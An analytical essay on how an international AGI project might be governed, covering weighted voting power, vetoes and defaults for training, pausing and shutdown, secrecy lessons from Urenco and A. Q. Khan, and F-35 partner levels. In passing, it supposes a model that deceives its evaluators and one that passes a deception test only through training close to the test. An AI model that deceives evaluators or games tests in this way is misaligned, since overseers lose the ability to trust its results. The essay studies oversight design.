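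Forethought's plan gives the United States at least 52 per cent of the votes, enough to make ordinary decisions alone. Its voting power index for these decisions is therefore 100 per cent, and every other member's is zero.

Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and, in the main text of the plan, the agreement of six of the nine founders. If only the founders vote, the United States has 52 of the 67 votes and the other eight have 15 together. Two-thirds of 67 is 44.7, so a proposal meets the two-thirds test if the United States supports it and fails otherwise. To meet the six-founder test, the United States also needs the support of at least five of the other eight.

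- The United States can find exactly five partners in 56 ways, six in 28, seven in 8 and all eight in 1. That makes 93 winning groups, and the United States is decisive in all of them.
- Japan is decisive only if the United States and exactly four of the other seven founders vote yes. Four founders can come from seven in 35 ways, so Japan is decisive in 35 groups, as is each of the other smaller founders.
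- The total is 93 + 8 × 35 = 373. The United States has 93/373 of the power, or 24.9 per cent, and each other founder has 35/373, or 9.4 per cent.

On major decisions, the United States would have 78 per cent of the votes but a quarter of the power, while Japan would have less than 3 per cent of the votes but more than 9 per cent of the power. Without the six-founder requirement, which the draft treaty does not include, the American power index would be 100 per cent on major decisions too.

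The index treats the power to pass a proposal and the power to stop one alike. The sociologist James Coleman proposed a separate measure for each in 1971, and Felsenthal and Machover recommend the two measures as a refinement. There are 93 groups of founders that can pass a major decision. The United States could defeat all of them by changing its vote, and Japan could defeat 35 (38 per cent). Another 419 groups are too weak to pass one. The United States could make 93 of these (22 per cent) strong enough by joining, and Japan 35 (8 per cent). Every founder is therefore much more able to block a major decision than to get one passed.

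Another common measure, the Shapley–Shubik index, gives the United States 44 per cent of the power and each other founder 7 per cent. If members join a proposal one at a time in random order, each member's share is the probability that it turns a losing group into a winning one. Felsenthal and Machover explain that this index estimates how much of a fixed prize a voter could bargain for, whereas the Banzhaf index measures influence over whether a proposal passes. The Banzhaf index therefore seems more suitable for a decision to release a model, but it may understate American power if the United States can offer chips or money for votes.

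Both measures depend only on the voting rule, not on which states tend to agree. If Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand always voted with the United States, this bloc of five would need only one of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany to pass a decision. The bloc would have 79 per cent of the power. Felsenthal and Machover warn against comparing index percentages under different rules, so a better comparison is Japan's chance of being decisive when all the others vote at random, which would fall from 13.7 to 6.3 per cent.

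### Wrong approvals and wrong refusals

In a research summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Forethought explains that it favors this design because it wants other countries to have real influence over only a small number of decisions, with the United States in charge from day to day. It expects this to make the plan more acceptable to the United States and less bureaucratic. Which decisions count as major is therefore as important as the voting threshold.

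The draft treaty's list of major decisions leaves out starting a training run, pausing one and shutting down a model already in use, so the United States could decide all of these alone. The other founders would have some indirect influence, because Forethought's proposal requires a supermajority to adopt the project's scaling policy, which would set safety conditions for development. The draft also doesn't specify who settles disputes about whether a decision is major. If a simple majority settles them, the United States would be able to do so alone.

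Drafters choosing a threshold have to weigh the harm of approving something dangerous against the harm of refusing something safe. Suppose that each of the nine founders judges a proposal correctly 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and votes accordingly. The table below shows the errors that the four main kinds of rule produce when votes are divided as above. The last row adds a simple count of founders for comparison.

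| Rule | Who can pass a proposal | Dangerous proposals approved | Safe proposals refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of votes | US alone | 30% | 30% |
| Two-thirds of votes | US alone | 30% | 30% |
| Double majority: two-thirds of votes and six of nine founders | US and any five others | 1.7% | 44% |
| Veto for every founder | All nine | 0.002% | 96% |
| Five of nine founders, one vote each | Any five | 10% | 10% |

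If safe and dangerous proposals are equally common, the count of founders does best when a wrong approval is at most about 4 times as bad as a wrong refusal. The double majority does best when it is between about 4 and 30 times as bad, and the veto does best above that. Weighted votes without a count of founders are never the best choice here, because they rely on one government's judgement.

The real differences between the rules would be smaller, because the founders would read many of the same test reports and so make many of the same mistakes. If all nine always erred together, every rule would be wrong 30 per cent of the time. Governments also vote for their own interests, which may have little to do with whether a model is safe. But the ratios give a rough way to sort decisions.

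| Decision | Cost of a wrong yes | Cost of a wrong no | Rule that seems to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | Wasted money, and a dangerous model that someone could steal | Lost time, perhaps a lost lead | Double majority |
| Deploying a model on the project's own servers | Harm until the project withdraws it | Lost income and benefits | Double majority for new models, simple majority for small updates |
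| Releasing the weights | Permanent access for everyone | Outsiders wait or pay | Veto for every founder |
| Changing a model's intended values | A model that serves some members against others | A known flaw remains | Double majority, with a veto on a few clauses |
| Pausing a training run | Idle machines | A dangerous run continues | Any three founders, for a limited time |
| Emergency shutdown | Interrupted services | Possibly irreversible harm | Any one founder, for a few days |

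The case for a veto is clearest for releasing the model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies, whereas members who wrongly refuse a release can still approve it a month later. Either rule based on votes alone would let the United States make this irreversible choice by itself. Under a double majority, six founders could publish a model that the other three expected an enemy to use against them.

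Deployment is easier to reverse than training, and a veto over it would do more damage. One government could withhold a useful medical model from everyone, or trade its consent for a favour on an unrelated matter. A simple majority is enough for routine updates, but an American government under commercial pressure might use that rule to rush out a new model. A two-thirds threshold would not restrain that government when only founders vote, so the protection has to come from requiring a minimum number of founders to agree.

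Much the same applies to large training runs, except that a refusal does more harm when a rival outside the project is close behind. Smaller runs could go ahead on a simple majority, since the founders would otherwise spend their time approving experiments.

Changing a model's values carries an additional risk, because the states in the majority might make the model loyal to them. Forethought's draft says that limits on these values should, for example, prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. A simple majority would let the United States remove such a clause. A double majority would let six founders favour themselves at the expense of the other three. Giving every founder a veto would protect the clause, but if the veto covered the whole document, one state could stop the others from correcting an obvious flaw.

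Wrongly approving a pause or shutdown usually does less harm than wrongly rejecting one, because approval stops the work. Simple and two-thirds majorities of votes would both leave the choice to the United States, which may have the most to lose from stopping. A double majority would let the United States or any four others prevent a pause. Giving each founder a veto would be the worst rule, since any one of them could keep a dangerous training run going.

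### A veto on starting and a veto on stopping

A blocking minority can secure whatever outcome follows a failed vote. Suppose a project needs a double majority both to start a large training run and to pause one. Britain, Canada, Germany and Japan think a proposed run is unsafe and vote no. The United States and the other four founders vote yes, but they are one founder short of the required majority, so the run does not start.

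After some changes to the plan, Britain, Canada, Germany and Japan agree to it and the run begins. Months later, tests find that the model deceives its evaluators. The United States and the four partners that voted with it before propose a pause. Britain, Canada, Germany and Japan have by now promised their companies early access, and they vote no. Again five founders vote yes and the motion fails, so the run continues. By voting no each time, four states with 11 per cent of the votes have first prevented training and then prevented a pause.

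The project could reverse the default by making permission to train expire unless the founders vote to continue. Any four worried states could then stop the run. In the example with 70 per cent accuracy, a dangerous run continues 44 per cent of the time if pausing needs a double majority, but only 1.7 per cent of the time if continuing needs one.

Frequent renewals would also create a problem, because founders could reject a safe run at any vote. If they judged it afresh every month, a safe run would have an 18 per cent chance of surviving three renewals and about a 0.1 per cent chance of surviving twelve. Renewals should therefore be few and come when there is new evidence, for example when a run reaches a set scale.

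The European Union recently changed a default in the other direction, from expiry to continuation. Until December 2025, its freeze on the Russian central bank's assets lapsed every six months unless all 27 member states renewed it, so any one of them could have ended it. On 12 December the Council adopted a new freeze by qualified majority, under a treaty article meant for economic emergencies. According to Euronews (2025), it covers €210 billion. *Article 122 TFEU* (Kreilinger, 2025) explains that the freeze now lasts until a qualified majority amends the law on a proposal from the Commission. A government that wanted to return the money, such as Hungary's, kept its vote but could no longer end the freeze alone.

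Hungary's prime minister called the step unlawful. *From Security to Economics* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) also argues that it breaches the EU treaties, because the freeze is mainly foreign policy, where the unanimity rule applies. Whether or not the step was lawful, it shows that a veto offers little protection if the majority can reclassify the decision. The founders of an AI project could guard against this by having an independent panel classify disputed decisions, with the higher threshold applying until the panel rules.

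Under the UN Security Council's 2015 resolution on Iran's nuclear programme, any participant in the nuclear deal could report that Iran had seriously failed to keep its commitments. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Under the ordinary procedure, Russia or China could have used its veto as a permanent member to block new sanctions. JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* describes the resolution's procedure as designed to prevent such a veto.

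Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025. On 19 September a resolution to continue sanctions relief for Iran received 4 votes in favour, 9 against and 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A later draft to extend the relief failed by the same margin, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, and the sanctions returned. Russia maintained that the three countries had no legal grounds to start the procedure.

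An AI project could let any founder report a serious breach of the safety rules. Permission to deploy the model would then end after 30 days unless a double majority renewed it. One state could therefore force a vote, but it would need three others, or the United States, to join it in refusing renewal. The treaty should define what counts as a breach and require evidence, since the accused party will probably dispute the report, as Russia did.

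### Deadlock when speed matters

The legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes argue that raising the required majority makes decisions harder to reach but leaves fewer states at risk of being outvoted on something that harms them. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough literature review, discusses their argument and finds that the strictest rules usually apply to money, security and treaty amendments. Frontier AI involves all three, so governments will probably ask for vetoes whether or not vetoes suit the decision.

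*Decision-making in international organizations* (Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues, 2021) provides the best comparative evidence, covering the output of 30 organisations from 1980 to 2011. Organisations that relied more on majority voting increased their output more in the long run. After the EU extended majority voting in 2009, it made about 120 more decisions from 2010 to 2011, close to the rise the paper's statistical model predicted. In the short run, organisations that already used majority voting widely gained from extending it, while those used to consensus did not.

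That supports the worry about deadlock, but Sommerer and colleagues counted decisions, and a safety rule may work by preventing some decisions. Their study also can't fully separate the effect of majority voting from its cause, since members that get on well may be readier to accept it. Kreilinger's account of the frozen assets is more direct evidence on speed. He concludes that dropping the unanimity requirement undoubtedly made the decision faster, but warns that the outvoted governments may retaliate by using vetoes they still have elsewhere.

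The harm from a slow vote depends on how close the project's rivals are. Forethought wants the project to have at least a short monopoly on AGI, partly so that it can slow down or pause for months at a time. With that monopoly, a slow vote would do little harm. If a rival is three months behind, the project could lose its lead during a four-month dispute, and the members that want to proceed may ignore the voting rule.

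One remedy is a veto with a time limit. Britain's House of Lords can delay most bills by about a year but cannot block them for good. A founder of an AI project could similarly delay a training run by 60 days to demand more tests. If a $38 billion data centre loses its value evenly over four years, 60 idle days would cost about $1.6 billion, though the chips could do other work in the meantime. The treaty would have to allow only one such delay for each proposal, because nine founders acting in turn could otherwise hold up a run for 540 days.

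Another remedy is to lower the threshold if members fail to decide, as Intelsat's interim agreement did for some decisions. Suppose a run needs five of the nine founders after 60 days, instead of six. In the example with 70 per cent accuracy, wrong refusals fall from 44 to 34 per cent, but wrong approvals more than triple, from 1.7 to 5.8 per cent. The side that wants to proceed also has less reason to compromise, because it can wait for the lower threshold. Lowering the threshold is therefore safest for votes to pause, and it should never apply to releasing the weights.

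Members can delegate power in advance for decisions that must be made within hours. The 1974 treaty that created the International Energy Agency, an organisation of oil-importing countries, does this for oil shortages. When the agency's staff find that supplies have fallen by 7 per cent, measures to reduce demand and share oil follow on a fixed timetable unless members vote by a special majority to prevent them. The *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, as amended in 2022 and published on Likumi.lv, still has separate rules for activating and ending the measures. But in the agency's first fifty years, members never used the full sharing system and preferred to sell oil from their reserves together, so the treaty is weak evidence that governments would let such a procedure run.

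Sommerer and colleagues found that organisations that gave independent officials more authority generally produced fewer decisions. They suggest that governments may spend time supervising these officials, or that the officials may take over decisions that governments used to make. This is a reason to delegate only a narrow power. A safety director could have the right to halt a run or withdraw a model for 72 hours, and any three founders could extend the halt to 30 days. After that, work would resume only if a double majority approved it.

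The director should be able to stop work but not start it, because an emergency power to deploy would bypass every threshold in the treaty. A sudden shutdown can also do harm if hospitals or power grids depend on the model, so the project should keep an older, well-tested version ready to replace it. The founders should appoint and dismiss the director by double majority. Under Forethought's draft, appointment and dismissal would be ordinary decisions, so the United States could dismiss a director who halted a run it backed.

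## Board seats for rival states and the protection of secrets

A vote on training or deployment is of little use to a director who cannot tell whether a model is dangerous. But the government that appointed the director may learn whatever the director learns. If that government could build frontier AI itself, every briefing might help it do so.

### What a director needs to know

| Information | Decisions that depend on it | What a rival could do with it |
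|---|---|---|
| Capability results | Deploying a model, releasing weights, pausing a run | Learn what is possible and how far behind it is |
| Safety findings | The same, and changing a model's values | Make its own models safer, or exploit flaws in the venture's |
| Training methods | Choosing between research plans | Build a comparable model sooner |
| Model weights | None, since directors can decide who holds the weights without seeing them | Run the model itself |
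| Security plans | Security spending, choice of sites | Break in |

Most votes depend on capability results and safety findings, which help a competitor less than training methods do. But a director may be unable to interpret a finding on its own. For example, a model may pass a test for deception because its developers made it honest or because they trained it on something very like the test, and somebody has to examine the training to find out which.

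Training methods are also easier to take than weights. The weights of a frontier model are a very large file, so a venture can limit how fast data leaves its machines and has a chance of noticing a theft. A training method may fit into a few sentences that a director can remember. Anthropic adopted limits on outgoing data in May 2025, but the security standard it was applying was not meant to stop insiders working for a state, as a rival's director would be.

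### Urenco's separation of ownership from knowledge

Urenco enriches uranium for power stations in gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that can also enrich it for nuclear weapons. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to set up Urenco in the Treaty of Almelo, signed in March 1970. Each country had the right to an equal interest. The British and Dutch governments still hold a third each, according to Urenco's *Governance*, and the German energy companies E.ON and RWE share the remaining third.

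The company's board runs the business, while a Joint Committee of the three governments controls who may learn how the centrifuges work. Under the treaty, the *Agreement on Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge* (UK Government, 1971), each government has one vote on the committee and every decision must be unanimous. The committee decides on security procedures, on exports and transfers of information to other countries, and on changes in ownership, and it can issue directives that the companies must carry out. The German government, which owns no shares, can therefore block a transfer that the other two governments and the whole board want.

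A country that leaves the treaty must still protect classified information until the parties agree on new terms. ITER's members, by contrast, keep free licences to its knowledge when they leave.

### How A. Q. Khan obtained the designs

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner, in May 1972. He never sat on Urenco's board or worked for the company directly. Laufer (2005), in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*, records that he visited the enrichment plant at Almelo within a week of starting, with his employers' consent but without official clearance. In September 1974, four months after India's first nuclear test, he offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister. Later that year the Dutch partner asked him to translate German centrifuge designs, and he had unsupervised access to them for 16 days.

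Khan left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers. Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978. Khan's network later supplied centrifuge parts to Iran and Libya, and probably to North Korea.

The treaty system should have stopped Khan, because citizens of a fourth country could see confidential information only with the Joint Committee's express agreement. Nobody asked the committee about him, as the British energy minister Norman Lamont told Parliament in a debate recorded in Hansard (1979). A British government file, summarised in Nonproarchive's *Part 1* (2021), contains conflicting accounts of what he was cleared to see. It also indicates that officials assumed anyone with a security clearance could safely see centrifuge designs, although the vetting had not been designed to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. FDO even let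 Khan take documents home to translate.

The Dutch authorities then kept quiet. FDO moved Khan off enrichment work in October 1975, as suspicion of him grew, but the Joint Committee did not receive even an interim report until June 1979. Meanwhile, Pakistan was buying parts from Urenco's European suppliers. Britain did not restrict exports of inverters, which control centrifuge motors, until November 1978. Tam Dalyell, the MP who raised the case, argued that an earlier Dutch warning might have led to earlier controls.

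*Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*, in Dawn, reports that Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister in 1975, later said the CIA had asked the Netherlands to let Khan go but watch him. If that is right, an American agency knew of the suspicions years before British ministers did, although Britain owned a third of the company.

The treaty set common security standards but left each country to enforce them at home. After the Khan affair, the Joint Committee judged the rules adequate in principle and demanded regular monitoring reports from the national security authorities. In the late 1980s Iraq nevertheless obtained Urenco designs from German engineers who had worked for a Urenco contractor.

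An AI venture with only close allies on its board would face the same risk of theft through its employees and suppliers as one that included rival states. Its security officers should immediately report any suspected theft to every member, because a member responsible for the theft would have reason to delay the report.

### Machines that their operators may not inspect

Urenco later moved its centrifuge technology into a separate firm, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which it owns equally with the French company Orano (formerly Areva). Both owners buy ETC's centrifuges, but *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013) explains that their plants are in principle "black boxes", meaning that the operators can run the machines without access to the technology inside. Under the 2005 Treaty of Cardiff, a committee of the British, Dutch, French and German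 governments must ensure that ETC's shareholders learn no more classified information than safe operation requires.

ETC has shared some centrifuge design information with nuclear regulators, who need to know that a plant is safe, and with people who assemble the centrifuges. An AI venture would likewise have to show some of its methods to whoever checks its safety.

The nearest equivalent for AI is remote access to a model, which protects secrets less well. Enriched uranium reveals little about the centrifuge that made it, whereas a developer can train a new model on an existing model's answers. The venture would have to watch for members that send huge numbers of queries to train their own models, but members may not want it to study their queries.

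Restricting what owners may know or decide also makes ownership less attractive. When Urenco's shareholders planned to sell in 2013, the Dutch government wanted the three governments to keep the power to approve shareholders, dismiss directors and remove voting rights. Hibbs and Rengifo report that interested buyers and officials for the other shareholders warned that these conditions would deter buyers. Ownership is still split three ways among the original countries.

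In June 2026 Urenco announced that the British government had asked it to help produce reactor fuel for defence purposes. The treaty forbids the joint companies to make weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons. It does not stop Britain from building a separate military plant with the shared technology, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026). The intergovernmental committees have no explicit power to refuse centrifuges to a member. Partners might still block the supply through their votes in ETC, but the Panel expects them to approve it, and the Dutch government has already indicated that it does not object.

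The Almelo rules were therefore much stricter about outsiders than about what a member did at home. In an AI venture with similar rules, the host could use jointly developed methods to build its own military model without breaking any export rule. A rival would probably want this loophole closed before it accepted a seat.

### American limits on foreign owners

If the United States hosts the venture and classifies its work, existing law limits what foreign directors may see. An American company under foreign ownership, control or influence cannot receive classified information until it adopts measures that keep the information from its foreign owners. The federal rule *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, available online in the eCFR, lists the main measures.

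| Measure | Foreign owner's position | What the owner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Too few votes to appoint a director | Its shares, but no influence over classified work |
| Security control agreement | Entitled to a seat, without control | The seat, but no unauthorised access to classified information |
| Special security agreement | Owns or controls the company | A minority of seats and a voice in business decisions |
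| Proxy agreement or voting trust | Owns or controls the company | Consent to a few fundamental transactions |

The standard board under a special security agreement has three independent American directors, one or two American executives and one or two representatives of the foreign owner, according to *Mitigation Agreements*, a guide from DCSA, the US defence agency that oversees these agreements. A foreign company that owned all the stock would therefore have between a sixth and a third of the seats. Its representatives could debate budgets and sales but could not join the committee that oversees classified work. The American subsidiary of BAE Systems, a British arms maker, operates under such an agreement.

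A proxy agreement goes further by giving the owner's votes to three American citizens, who cast them as they think best. The government must approve these citizens, and they must have no previous ties to the company or its owner. They need the owner's approval only to sell a substantial part of the company's assets, pledge its stock, merge or reorganise it, dissolve it, or file for bankruptcy.

These rights would protect a state that joined for the money, but they would not give a state that joined out of fear of a dangerous model any say over training, deployment or release of the weights. Proxies could also upset the balance of votes. In the six-member venture with separate keys for profits and votes, the United States has 33.3 per cent of the votes and China 18.3. If American proxies cast China's votes, Americans would control 51.6 per cent, a simple majority. The proxies would be formally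 independent, but China would be unlikely to regard them as its representatives.

Keeping the work unclassified would not remove the problem. The US government reviews foreign investments for security risks, and eCFR's *Control* says that an investor has control if it can decide important matters through board representation or a special share, even if it never uses that power. Since 2018 the government has also been able to review smaller stakes in critical-technology companies if they bring a board or observer seat, or access to non-public technical information. Bostrom notes that such reviews can lead to limits on foreign investors' voting rights and access to information. A treaty that promised China an informed director would need changes to American law or exemptions from it. Without them, China might not be able to use the seat in practice.

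### Ways to give a seat less information

An observer can attend meetings but not vote. If observers leave the room whenever directors discuss secrets, they learn little more than the agenda and the result. That could still give their governments early warning of a large training run.

A director with a security clearance could see much more than one without, but American agencies are unlikely to clear a Chinese official. China and the United States could instead agree on a citizen of a third country, who would vote on China's behalf without telling Beijing what the secret papers contained. Both governments would have to vet this person, because a clearance from one would not reassure the other.

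**A separate political committee** would follow Urenco's example. The rival state would vote on releasing weights, admitting members and transferring technology, while a business board that excluded the rival would choose the research methods. This works best where refusing is the safe choice, because a government can veto a release of the weights without knowing how the developers trained the model. But it needs evidence to approve a release sensibly or to judge whether a pause is necessary.

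**Independent evaluators** could supply that evidence. They would test the model, examine its training and tell every member only whether the model had met agreed standards. The Treaty of Almelo offers a way to appoint them. In a dispute between two countries, each chooses one arbitrator and those two choose the chairman. Evaluators chosen this way could publish a majority finding and record any dissent. Members would also need to know that the venture was using the model the evaluators had tested. The evaluators could compute a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors could later compare that fingerprint with the fingerprint of the model in use.

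Reporting only the conclusion of an evaluation still gives rivals information. If evaluators report that a model has failed the standard for cyber-attacks, a rival learns that such a capability is achievable. The venture could report only an overall pass or fail, but a director who has to vote on a remedy needs to know roughly what went wrong.

Restricted reading rooms would let directors study documents under guard, without phones or copying equipment. Such rooms protect long, detailed material, such as computer code, far better than simple ideas. A reading room would have made it harder for Khan to copy blueprints, but he would still have remembered much of what he translated. Because directors could not send the papers home for analysis, they would also have to bring technical advisers, any of whom could leak.

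| Arrangement | What the venture has to trust | What the rival has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | That the observer hears only what was intended | That the others do not decide everything important in private |
| Cleared director | That nobody recruits the director | A person who cannot fully explain a vote |
| Political committee | That the rival will not use its veto for unrelated demands | Facts supplied by the venture's staff |
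| Independent evaluators | That they keep methods secret | That they are competent and saw the real model |
| Reading room | That readers do not carry away the essential ideas | That the papers are complete |

Forethought suggests another approach, which gives states power without giving them information. If the technology allows it, the project would encrypt the weights and distribute parts among the nine founders. Decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree, so any four could block it. This would protect stored weights well, but the project has to decrypt a model to run it, and whoever controls the machines may then be able to copy it. The founders would also have shutdown switches, which a hostile member could use to sabotage the project.

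### Whether to admit a rival

The main argument for excluding rival states is that one could join, learn the most useful methods and leave to build its own system. This would shorten the project's lead, leaving less time for safety tests. Forethought lists weaker information security as a drawback of an international project because more actors take part. Bostrom raises the same worry about an organisation with staff from nearly 200 countries.

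Excluding a rival protects secrets less than it seems to, however. Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation concluded in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that developers could not yet defend their weights against a determined operation by the most capable states. A rival outside the project would keep trying to steal the project's weights, and it would have no dividend or vote to lose if the members caught it.

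An excluded rival also has more reason to build its own AI. It expects no share of the profits, and it may assume the worst because it cannot see what the project is doing. In its 2025 report on Intelsat, Forethought acknowledged that including China could reduce racing and the risk of war. If China joined under the 2026 plan, it would have to invest slightly over $10 billion of a $1 trillion total to meet the 1 per cent threshold for a board representative.

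There is little evidence that a board seat would persuade a great power to stop its own AI project. Bostrom concedes that the chance to buy voting shares is not enough at present to make rivals do so, though he thinks it might slightly reduce the urgency or scale of their projects.

Whether to give a rival state a seat depends on how much the seat would change its behaviour. Suppose a restricted seat lowers the chance that the rival builds its own frontier system from 90 to 80 per cent, but raises the chance of a serious leak by 20 percentage points. The seat is then worthwhile only if a leak would do less than half as much harm as a separate programme. Regular briefings on training methods would make a leak far more likely without giving the rival much more reason to stop, so they are hard to justify.

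Safety findings are different because much of the evidence that racing could end in catastrophe would be of limited help in building a competing model. A rival would also need to see this evidence more than anything else. Bostrom thinks that even great powers might slow down and rely on a shared project if the danger became overwhelmingly clear. The venture could share the evidence through evaluators, after repairing any flaws that an attacker could use, and give the rival a veto over releasing the weights.

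In return, the rival should open its own large data centres to inspection. Without inspections, the other members would give the rival votes and information in exchange for a promise they could not check.

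## Graded membership: F-35 partner levels and access to models

A joint AI project could offer states several levels of membership, each with its own price and privileges, instead of only a full seat or exclusion. The United States did this when it invited allies to help develop the F-35, a stealth fighter built by the American company Lockheed Martin. Eight countries joined its development at three levels.

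### What each level bought

The terms below come from *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition* (2003), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The pledges include non-cash contributions, such as Denmark's loan of an F-16 for flight tests.

| | Level | Pledge ($ million) | Posts in the programme office | Permitted use of project data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | I | 2,056 | 10 | Any version of the F-35 |
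| Italy | II | 1,028 | 5 | Two of the three versions |
| Netherlands | II | 800 | 3 | One version, and its F-16s |
| Turkey | III | 175 | 1 | The development project only |
| Australia, Canada | III | 150 each | 1 each | The development project only |
| Denmark, Norway | III | 125 each | 1 each | The development project only |

The eight partner countries together paid about 14 per cent of the F-35's development cost, and the United States paid the rest. The prices of the partner levels were negotiable. The Netherlands joined at Level II for $800 million, although the American target for that level was about $1.25 billion.

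Britain's payment gave it influence over the design. The programme wrote British military needs into the aircraft's requirements, and Britain took part in choosing the main contractor. Level III partners had no direct vote on requirements. Their access to information was much closer to Britain's, since Denmark's one officer could read most of the unclassified documents that Britain's ten could. Every partner could also expect to receive its aircraft before later customers, in an order that depended on each partner's contribution, and perhaps to receive a share of the levies on sales to those customers.

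No partner level guaranteed a country's companies any work. They had to compete for contracts, and American firms often needed export licences before inviting them to bid. One partner told GAO that licence delays had kept some of its companies out of competitions.

Britain's $2 billion contribution to the F-35 was about 8 per cent of the estimated development cost, according to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Lightning II* (2024). By 2003 the estimate had risen to $33.1 billion. Partners did not have to share the increase, so Britain's payment covered only 6.2 per cent, but it kept its ten posts. If an AI project's costs quadrupled in a year, a member that had paid 8 per cent would be covering only 2 per cent and would keep its privileges. An AI project should therefore set the contribution for each level as a percentage of each year's spending.

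The partner levels applied only to development. The later agreement on production and upgrades has no levels and divides costs according to how many aircraft each partner plans to buy.

### Partners and later customers

The F-35 Joint Program Office currently lists seven foreign partners. It separately lists the countries that buy the aircraft through the American government's arms-sales system, such as Japan, Israel, Poland and Germany. These customers are not parties to the agreement that governs the programme. Congress reviews sales to them but not sales to partners.

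Ordering many aircraft does not make a country a partner. Japan has ordered or pledged to buy 147, more than any partner except the United States, while Denmark is a partner with 27. When Japan asked about joining in 2019, the Pentagon said the partnership had closed to new members in July 2002.

### Control of the software

The F-35 depends on software that Lockheed Martin keeps updating, and no partner level gave a state control over it. In 2009 an American programme official told Reuters that no partner would receive the source code. Partners can change the mission data, the files that help the aircraft recognise foreign radars and missiles, but several prepare these files in laboratories at an American air base in Florida. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that even Britain signed the production agreement only after a dispute over how much technical cooperation it would get.

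Partners also have to wait for upgrades. The US Air Force stopped accepting new F-35s in July 2023 because the software for the latest upgrade was not ready. Britain, the only Level I partner, cannot decide when its F-35s will be able to use a British-designed missile, the Spear 3. Britain's National Audit Office reported in July 2025 that the aircraft would not carry it until the early 2030s.

The American government has less control over the F-35 than its partners may have assumed. It holds only limited rights to the aircraft's technical data, and DVIDS's *The F-35 Joint Program Office and Lockheed Martin Announce F-35-in-a-Box Agreement* describes an agreement that lets Air Force and Navy programmers help maintain the onboard software. Air forces don't own their spare parts either. GAO found that all of them, American and foreign, draw on a common pool that Lockheed Martin, the main contractor,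 manages. An AI project that hires a private developer could end up in the same position, with member governments voting on decisions but depending on the company for the knowledge needed to keep the model running. Forethought's draft treaty partly guards against this by making the project the owner of its models and other intellectual property.

### Israel's exception

Israel never became an F-35 partner. It pledged about $50 million as a "security cooperation participant", which entitled it to briefings, studies of how its own systems might fit, and the chance to request a version of the aircraft, but no post in the programme office. Yet it obtained more freedom to modify the F-35 than most partners have. It added an open software system on top of the aircraft's operating system to run its own applications, and it has its own electronic-warfare equipment and weapons.

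The exception does not cover Lockheed Martin's underlying software, and Israel still needs parts from abroad. In February 2024 a Dutch appeals court ordered the government to stop exporting F-35 parts to Israel, many of which came from a regional warehouse in the Netherlands.

Israel's F-35 terms depended more on its relationship with the United States than on any payment scale. If an AI project's host can make similar side deals, members will have less confidence in the published terms for each level. The treaty could at least require the host to disclose such deals, or to offer the same terms to every member at the same level as the recipient.

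### The removal of Turkey

Turkey was a Level III partner that planned to buy 100 aircraft. It pledged half a per cent of the development cost, but its companies won an estimated 6 to 7 per cent of the programme's industrial work, according to Newdick (2026), in *Turkey’s F-35 Comeback Bid Still Hinges On Getting Rid Of Russian S-400s*.

In July 2019 Turkey began to receive the S-400, a Russian air-defence system, and within days the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on Turkey's Decision* (2019) argued that Russia would use the S-400 to learn about the F-35's capabilities. Yetkin (2019) reported that the Pentagon maintained it had acted "in alignment" with the other partners. The Turkish Foreign Ministry's *Press Release Regarding the U.S.’s removing of Turkey from F35 Program* (2019) called the removal unilateral and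 complained that nobody had answered Turkey's proposal for a joint working group.

Turkey lost influence over the F-35 programme before its membership ended. In June the Pentagon left it out of a meeting of the partners' leaders and decided to keep updating the programme's governing documents without Turkish input, according to MilitarySpot. In July its staff lost access to the programme office, and its pilots in Arizona had until the end of the month to go home.

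Turkish companies made 937 parts for the F-35, but this gave Turkey little protection, because the Pentagon had been planning since 2018 to buy them elsewhere, according to AIN's *Turkey Removed from F-35 Program* (2019). American suppliers took over much of the work at first, and Norway and the Netherlands took on engine maintenance. DefenceTalk reports that the Pentagon estimated that Turkey would lose more than $9 billion in projected work over the programme's life. Turkey says it had also paid about $1.4 billion. Six jets it paid for have stayed in the United States since 2019, according to Semafor's *‘At a standstill’* (2026).

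On 1 December 2026 President Trump announced that Turkey had agreed to give up its S-400s and would get F-35s. The State Department told Newdick that the American position had not changed. A 2019 law forbids the transfer of F-35s to Turkey while it has the S-400, and no country has publicly agreed to take the system. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Turkey (Türkiye)*, Trump could waive a separate set of sanctions on national security grounds, but Congress would have time to review the waiver. Israel also opposes the sale because it fears losing its military edge, according to Axios' *Trump signals openness to selling Turkey F-35 fighter jets* (2026).

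Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump says US will supply F-35 jets to Türkiye* reports that Turkey wants to rejoin the programme and receive its original 100 aircraft on the initial terms. Turkey might get the aircraft, but its old share of the work will be harder to recover because companies in other countries now do it.

### Fears of dependence in 2025 and 2026

Early in 2025 the American government pressed Denmark to give up Greenland and briefly cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine. Some buyers began to ask whether the United States could disable their F-35s. The programme office denied that the aircraft had a "kill switch". Even without one, the United States could gradually deprive an air force of the use of its jets by withholding new software and spare parts.

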